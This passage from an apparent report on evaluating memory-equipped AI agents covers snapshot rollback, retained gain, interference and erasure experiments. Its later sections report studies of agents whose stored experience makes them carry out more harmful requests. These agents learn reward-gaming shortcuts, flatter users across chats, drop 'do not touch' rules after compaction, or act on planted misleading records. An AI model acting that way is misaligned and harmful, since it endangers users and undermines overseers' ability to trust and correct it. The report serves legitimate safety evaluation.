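An evenly spaced grid is safer when the tester doesn't know the shape of the curve in advance. With 64 snapshots, they could test every eighth one, then use binary search only between neighbours with different scores. A grid can still miss a gain that appears and disappears between two of its points. Making more comparisons also raises the chance of seeing a false jump. If each of eight comparisons has a 5% chance of showing one, the chance of at least one is roughly one in three.

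The points on the grid can mark amounts of experience instead of dates. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a study of an agent that saves corrections to its failed actions, tests the store after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks. *ManimAgent* (2026) describes an agent for visual education and tests it with 0, 50, 100 and 200 stored records. Task counts and record counts can differ widely, because one task may add several records and another none. ManimAgent saved about 210 records from 39 tasks.

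*COUNTERMEM* also repeats its test with five task orders. This matters because the date of a gain in a single history may only reflect the order in which the tasks arrived.

### Scores by snapshot and capability

A single score for each snapshot can hide a loss in one kind of work behind a gain in another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a table with a row for each snapshot and a column for each capability. For the shop's assistant, the gains over a fresh copy might look like this, in points:

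| Snapshot | Running tests (learned in week 1) | Releases (learned in week 5) | Refund reports (learned in week 9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | +20 | 0 | +1 | +7 |
| Week 5 | +19 | +30 | −1 | +16 |
| Week 9 | +8 | +28 | +25 | +20 |
| Week 12 | +8 | +27 | +24 | +20 |

The gains of 20, 30 and 25 points show how much the agent improved at each kind of work just after learning it. The figures below them in each column show how much of that improvement lasted. The figures above them should be close to zero, because the agent had not yet learned that work. If one is clearly positive, earlier experience may have carried over, or the answers may have leaked.

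The average rises until week 9 and then holds steady, so it doesn't show that the agent has lost more than half its gain at running tests. Retained gain, the later gain divided by the original one, measures this loss.

The ratio is 8 / 20 = 0.40 for running tests after eleven weeks and 27 / 30 = 0.90 for releases after seven weeks. Like normalized gain, it becomes unreliable when the denominator is small.

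Retained gain can fall because time has passed or because the agent has since saved other records, an effect known in the framework as interference. Under the framework, testers report the delay, the number of new records, how similar they are to the old ones, and whether they conflict with them. Testers can use snapshots to test for interference directly. If the log lists 40 notes about a different database that the assistant saved between weeks 5 and 9, the tester can restore the week 5 snapshot, add only those notes, and run the tests again. If the gain drops from 19 points to about 8, the new notes are the likely cause.

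A record can lose its effect while it is still in the store. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, an agent using GPT-4o-mini kept every word of its history in a simple search-based memory, but its accuracy on facts that never changed fell by 37 points between session 8 and session 50. As similar facts piled up, the search more often returned the wrong ones, and the agent usually gave a confident wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know.

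### When the model changed too

Running every snapshot on today's model shows what each old store is worth to that model, which may differ from what it was worth at the time. Suppose the provider updated the shop assistant's model in the second month and both versions are still available. The tester can then run three stores on each:

| Store | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 40% | 48% |
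| Night before the update | 46% | 50% |
| Today | 47% | 55% |

On the night of the update, the assistant's score rose from 46% to 50% because of the new model, and it later reached 55% as the assistant saved more notes. The notes saved before the update added 6 points to the old model's score but only 2 to the new one's. If the tester had used only the new model, most of the gain from notes would seem to date from after the update, although users were already benefiting from them before it.

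The effects of the model and the store may overlap, as in the four-version calculation for a memory store and a skill library, so the tester should report the whole table. The same design works for a change of scaffold. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the tester can fill in only the right-hand column, and nobody can measure how much the early notes helped at the time.

A new model also changes what the agent writes to memory from then on. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* counted the facts that survived in memory after a deliberate change of model. Search-based memories that keep the original text lost no extra facts. But one memory that the model regularly rewrites lost 64 percentage points more of its facts after a switch between two versions of Claude Haiku than without the switch. The loss depended on how the particular model rewrote the memory, and a model that was stronger overall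 could lose more.

Snapshots can't show what the old model would have written to memory after the update, because that store never existed. To find out, the tester would have to restore the store from the night before the update and repeat the later work with the old model.

### From a date to a cause

Something else may have changed on the same day as the score. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, examined an agent that translates database code from Oracle's system to another one, PostgreSQL. The agent learned from seven batches of examples. After each batch, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on the same 367 pieces of code. The score, from 0 to 1, measures agreement with a related example in the PostgreSQL documentation:

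| Batches | Stored experiences | Verified as successful | Score | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.141 | Checklist |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.151 | Checklist |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 0.150 | Checklist |
| 5 | 250 | 0 | 0.152 | Examples |
| 6 | 300 | 0 | 0.153 | Examples |
| 7 | 311 | 1 | 0.155 | Examples |

The score rises as the memory grows, but Grynets and colleagues conclude that the later rises coincided with two events rather than with growing knowledge. According to the logs, the agent switched its strategy for every test item at once after batch 5, from following a checklist to copying the style of earlier examples. After batch 7, it had its first verified success, and it received that one example for 356 of the 367 items.

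The strategy switch may not have caused a rise either. When the researchers combined the final memory with the original strategy, the agent scored 0.161, slightly more than the 0.155 it scored with the new strategy. But that comparison applies only to the final memory. To explain the rise after batch 5, a tester would need to restore the memory from that point and run it with the strategy from batch 4.

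The test was also weak because it overlapped with the agent's experience, a problem that dating the gain carefully can't fix. For 72% of the test items, the reference answer was also the answer to a training example. On the other 103 items, a version of the agent with memory and a fixed strategy scored only 0.002 higher than one with no memory, a difference that could easily be chance.

Once the tester has confirmed a change between two neighbouring snapshots, they can compare the files to see what the agent added, rewrote or deleted. Suppose the score rises between snapshots 37 and 38, and the only additions are the release script and two notes. The tester makes a copy of snapshot 38 without the script and a copy of snapshot 37 with it. If the score falls in the first copy and rises in the second, the script is very likely the cause. If neither score changes, the tester does the same with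 the notes. A script may also work only with a note that explains it, so the tester may need to move both. When removing an item, the tester has to remove every copy of it, including any in summaries and search indexes.

### Erasing one technique

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used this kind of erasure on agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island. The agents could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, but had no assigned task. The island and the agents' context reset every hour, but their notes stayed. One agent had written down that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks.

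The researchers then gave this agent an hour to build as many five-block towers as it could. It averaged six towers with its memory intact and two after they erased every mention of the technique. The island's 12 starting blocks are enough for only two towers, so the result is consistent with the agent no longer knowing how to get more blocks. Its scores on three other goals did not change, which suggests that the erasure had not damaged its memory in general.

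Erasure can also improve an agent. Another agent had noted, wrongly, that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Without that note, it built taller towers. A third agent had learned to throw a block higher by jumping first. When the researchers erased that technique, its time to throw a block onto the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But when it was allowed to climb, it got more objects onto that point than before, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them. A tester should run the whole probe set after an erasure, because one note can help with some tasks and hurt with others.

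These results are good evidence that particular notes affected particular abilities, but they come from three agents that the researchers chose. Each version was run five times on each goal, which is too few to rule out modest changes on the three goals that seemed unaffected. The study also doesn't report erasing an unrelated passage of the same length, which would be a useful control.

An agent may also relearn the erased technique during the test. One agent with no previous experience discovered the rock technique within its hour and built five towers. Erasure therefore measures how much it helps to know a technique at the start of a task, which is less when the agent can easily discover it.

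### When an item was stored and when it mattered

An item can sit in the store for some time before it affects what the agent does. If the shop's assistant saved its release script in week 4 but the next release was in week 7, three records would give different answers about when it mattered:

| Record | What it shows | Date for the release script |
|---|---|---|
| Log of writes | When the agent stored the item | Week 4 |
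| Log of reads and tool calls | When the agent first used it at work | Week 7 |
| Probe set run on snapshots | When the store could first improve a test score | Week 4 |

The probe set gives the earlier date because it includes a release task even for weeks when the company made no release. Without that task, the probe set would not detect the script at all. To find when the company began to benefit, the tester also needs the log of reads and evidence that the script changed the result when the agent called it.

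Cloos and colleagues saved each agent's memory every hour, so they could trace individual discoveries. In hour 6, one agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high. It tested the idea by throwing a block while falling, found that the block went lower than one thrown from the ground, and saved the rule. In hour 7, with a new context window, it returned to the finding, measured which timing worked best and updated the note. After the next context reset, it used the note to plan a throw from a raised platform. It predicted a height of about 54 units, and the block reached 62.

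Six of the 13 agents made the same discovery, between hour 5 and hour 23. One of them had suggested the right explanation in hour 6, dropped it, and confirmed it only in hour 23. A search of its notes for the first mention would have given a date 17 hours too early. The researchers compared goal scores only at zero and 30 hours of experience, so the study doesn't show when each agent's score began to rise. Running the goals on the hourly copies would show this.

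Old records can also start to affect behaviour when the agent has written nothing new. The database agent had stored failed attempts since its first batch. When it switched strategies after batch 5, a software fault put these attempts into the prompt without the label marking them as failures. A tester who looked only at what the agent had added in batch 5 would have missed this change.

### Rollback in real deployments

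None of these studies used rollback to date a gain in an agent that people relied on for real work. The nearest case is the computational chemistry agent in *Magnolia*, whose developers replayed tasks with its memory on and off. That test can show whether the memory helps, but not when it began to help. Su and colleagues tested *ChronoMem* on two conversation benchmarks they had adapted for rollback, and say their results don't fully describe how it would behave in production.

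The method is feasible for an agent that keeps its memory in text files, since nightly copies take little space. A complete log and continued access to the old model are harder to secure. Old copies may also contain personal information that a user has since asked the company to delete, and the company may have to remove it from every copy. If it does, the restored memory will differ from what the agent had at the time, and the log should record the change.

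## Changes in refusals and other safety-relevant behaviour

An agent's stored experience can change what it agrees to do, as well as how skilled it is. To measure this, testers give the fresh copy and the copy with memory requests that a safe agent should refuse, or user mistakes that it should correct, and compare how often each does so. Two research groups have found that agents carry out more harmful requests once they have stored experience, even when all of it came from harmless work.

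*Learning on the Job* lists the need for a new safety evaluation among the drawbacks of updating a model's weights. An agent that learns through notes doesn't update its weights, but these results suggest that it still needs a new evaluation.

### Scoring behaviour and ability separately

Suppose the shop's assistant attempts 100 ordinary tasks and 100 harmful requests, such as sending customers' card details to a private address. It also gets 100 requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as deleting fake customers from a test database. These are invented results:

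| Measure | Fresh copy | Accumulated copy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 48% | 55% | +7 |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 84% | −12 |
| Harmful requests carried out | 3% | 13% | +10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 6% | −4 |

The danger appears only in the middle rows. A company that looked at just the first row would conclude that the assistant had improved. The last row is also an improvement, since the assistant now refuses legitimate requests less often.

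Refusals and failed attempts need separate scores, because an agent may agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. Notes that make the agent more competent can therefore increase the harm it does without changing how often it refuses. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated household tasks, 38.9% of these cases happened mainly because the experience helped the agent overcome a formatting problem that had stopped it from completing the task.

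Because normalized gain is unstable near a perfect score, testers should report raw counts for refusals.

### Refusals after harmless work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the agent worked on a set of software bugs for three rounds. It then received 160 requests to write malicious code, with and without the strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%.

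The number of refusals fell from about 159 to 87, and the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. On the remaining 40 or so requests, the agent with strategies neither refused nor succeeded. The change is very large, but it comes from one model and one test, without a placebo control.

Zhao and colleagues, a separate group, tested more models and added that control. Their agents used Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank and learned only from harmless tasks. After learning with Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests, with increases of 1.8 to 14 points.

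With ReasoningBank, the researchers also replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful requests that the agents carried out on BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, and on the household test:

| Model | Browser, no experience | Browser, with experience | Browser, extra text | Household, no experience | Household, with experience | Household, extra text |
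|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The extra text alone barely changed the rates, so the content of the experience probably caused most of the rise. The control isn't perfect, because longer instructions might also make an agent more careful. Irrelevant notes in the same format would be a better control.

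The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, carried out more harmful requests than any other model in the browser and fewer than any other in the household. It may have failed at more of the household tasks rather than refusing them, which is another reason to count refusals separately.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the notes agents usually save, which explain how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each note was harmless on its own.

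When the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's memory, the refusals stored there largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour. However, the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse.

### Learning from the wrong reward

An agent can also learn bad behaviour from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance had earned good ratings by taking a shortcut, and followed each with a new request. In one medical case, the agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases with the history, while none of the seven models gave any without it.

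*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without memory. The other ten, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged:

| Scenario | Unsafe answers without memory | Unsafe answers with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53% | 89% |
| Customer service | 1% | 98% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% |

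The rise in customer service is too large and consistent to be chance, even with only about ten cases per scenario. In the sales row, more than half of the answers were unsafe even without memory, which is why the comparison copy is necessary. Warnings in the prompt worked unevenly. A warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales, but they stayed at 100% in customer service.

This kind of change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also ran a customer service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The result comes from one history and ten test questions, but it suggests that testing an early snapshot may miss the problem.

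A skill library carries similar risks. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a tool to unpack archive files, then reuses it on an archive that may contain a malicious file path. Across 25 such cases and eight models, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. The 2026 repeat found rates between 24% and 56%, compared with zero before the agents could save tools. But that baseline had to be zero, because the study counted a failure only if the agent reused a saved tool. A fresh copy might write an equally unsafe tool during the task, and a fair test would count that too.

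### Agreeing with the user in later chats

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It normally ends with the conversation, but an agent with memory can save the user's claim and rely on it later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks on two agent frameworks (Hermes and OpenClaw) and 16 models.

In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything instead. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a guide for clients with cluttered rooms, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item. The researchers cleared the conversation and caches between the two chats, so the claim could reach the second chat only through the agent's notes.

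Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't, so an agent can side with a claim it has no record of. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as fact.

The difference of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of memory, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they would have agreed with anyway. The gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, so this selection explains only part of it. A better test would be to copy the agent after the first chat, erase the claim from one copy and ask both copies the same questions.

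Newer models failed less often. With Hermes, the average failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But answers from the latest models in four families still relied on the claim in 40.8% of runs with a saved note, compared with 16.8% of runs without one.

Using MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. A strong instruction against saving the claim lowered failures in Hermes from 35.3% to 29.3%. It reduced the share of runs with a saved claim by only 8.6 percentage points, which alone should have lowered failures by about three points. The instruction must have had another effect, perhaps making the remaining notes state the claim less firmly. Asking the agent to correct its notes worked better than telling it in conversation that the claim was wrong.

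Scoring this behaviour takes judgement, because remembering what a user likes is often the purpose of memory. If the user had asked for help with their own room, following their preference might have been good service.

### Instructions lost when memory is compressed

Agents also forget instructions. When the context window fills up, many agents replace the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

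| Type of instruction | Example for the shop's assistant | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Add a discount field to the checkout page | 6.2% |
| How to work | Run the tests before every change | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not touch the payment code | 36.8% |

When a summary omits details of the task, the agent can often recover them from the work it has already done. It can't recover a rule about what not to touch this way, because unfinished code contains no trace of the rule. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule stays lost unless the user repeats it. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found a similar pattern after three rounds of compaction, when 62.0% of general knowledge survived but 36.3% of corrections to the agent's procedures did.

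Summaries can also broaden an instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants short answers on one project. If the summary leaves out the project, the agent may give short answers everywhere. The same could happen to a permission, such as one to delete files in a single folder.

One remedy is to copy rules unchanged instead of summarising them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes software that does this. The software can still lose a rule if it fails to identify the rule or runs out of space.

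To test whether an agent still follows an instruction after its history has been summarised, the suitable comparison is a copy that still has the original text, because a fresh instance never received the instruction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does this by comparing an agent's next action at one decision point when it has the full history, a summary, or a history cut to the same length as the summary. With the summary, the agent more often kept working when it should have stopped. This method measures behaviour directly, whereas counting the rules in a summary doesn't show whether the agent breaks the missing ones.

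### Choosing which history to test

An assessor must first decide whose filled memory store to test. A real customer's store is the most realistic, but it may contain private messages, passwords and details about people who never agreed to the test. The customer has to consent, and the cloned agent needs simulated tools so that it can't email anyone or spend money. The test logs will repeat some of the private data and need the same protection as the store.

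Shao and colleagues recommend automatically removing personal information and keeping only essential data. For a behaviour test, replacing names and addresses with consistent substitutes is better than deleting them, because gaps could make the notes harder to use. If the customer can run the test with the original memory store on their own systems, the assessor can check whether the substitutes changed the results.

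A synthetic history avoids most of these problems. The assessor can write it by hand, as in the 40 cases, or let the agent build it by working with simulated users. Handwritten histories take little effort to write and are easy to control, but they only show what the agent would do with those notes, not how likely it is to write them.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, combined the two methods. They mixed correct and subtly misleading records in the agent's memory, then ran three rounds in which a simulated user could reward risky shortcuts. With Qwen3-235B, 76.9% of answers to the advice questions were unsafe in the first round and 83.1% in the third. Most of the danger therefore came from the records the researchers had planted rather than from what the agent added later. Such a test shows how an agent behaves when its memory contains misleading records, but it can't estimate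 how often this happens with ordinary customers.

One memory store also can't represent all users. In the sycophancy tests, agents saved the claim in 10.1% to 72.8% of runs, depending on the model and framework. Users also differ in what they ask for and which answers they reward.

Suppose 1 customer in 20 has a memory store that makes the agent unsafe. An assessor who tests one random store has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however many times they repeat the test on that store. Testing 20 random stores still leaves a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰), and the assessor would need to test 59 to bring that chance below 5%. The assessor should report results for the worst stores as well as the average, and keep deliberately harmful histories separate from the random sample.

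Testers who publish a safety result need to report whether the memory store was empty or filled, how they filled it, and how many histories they used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives separate results with and without memory, which is more useful than a single score. But it describes both agents that fill their own memory and "40 designed cases", each with a list of past experiences, so it is unclear whether the agents wrote any of the experiences used in the tests.
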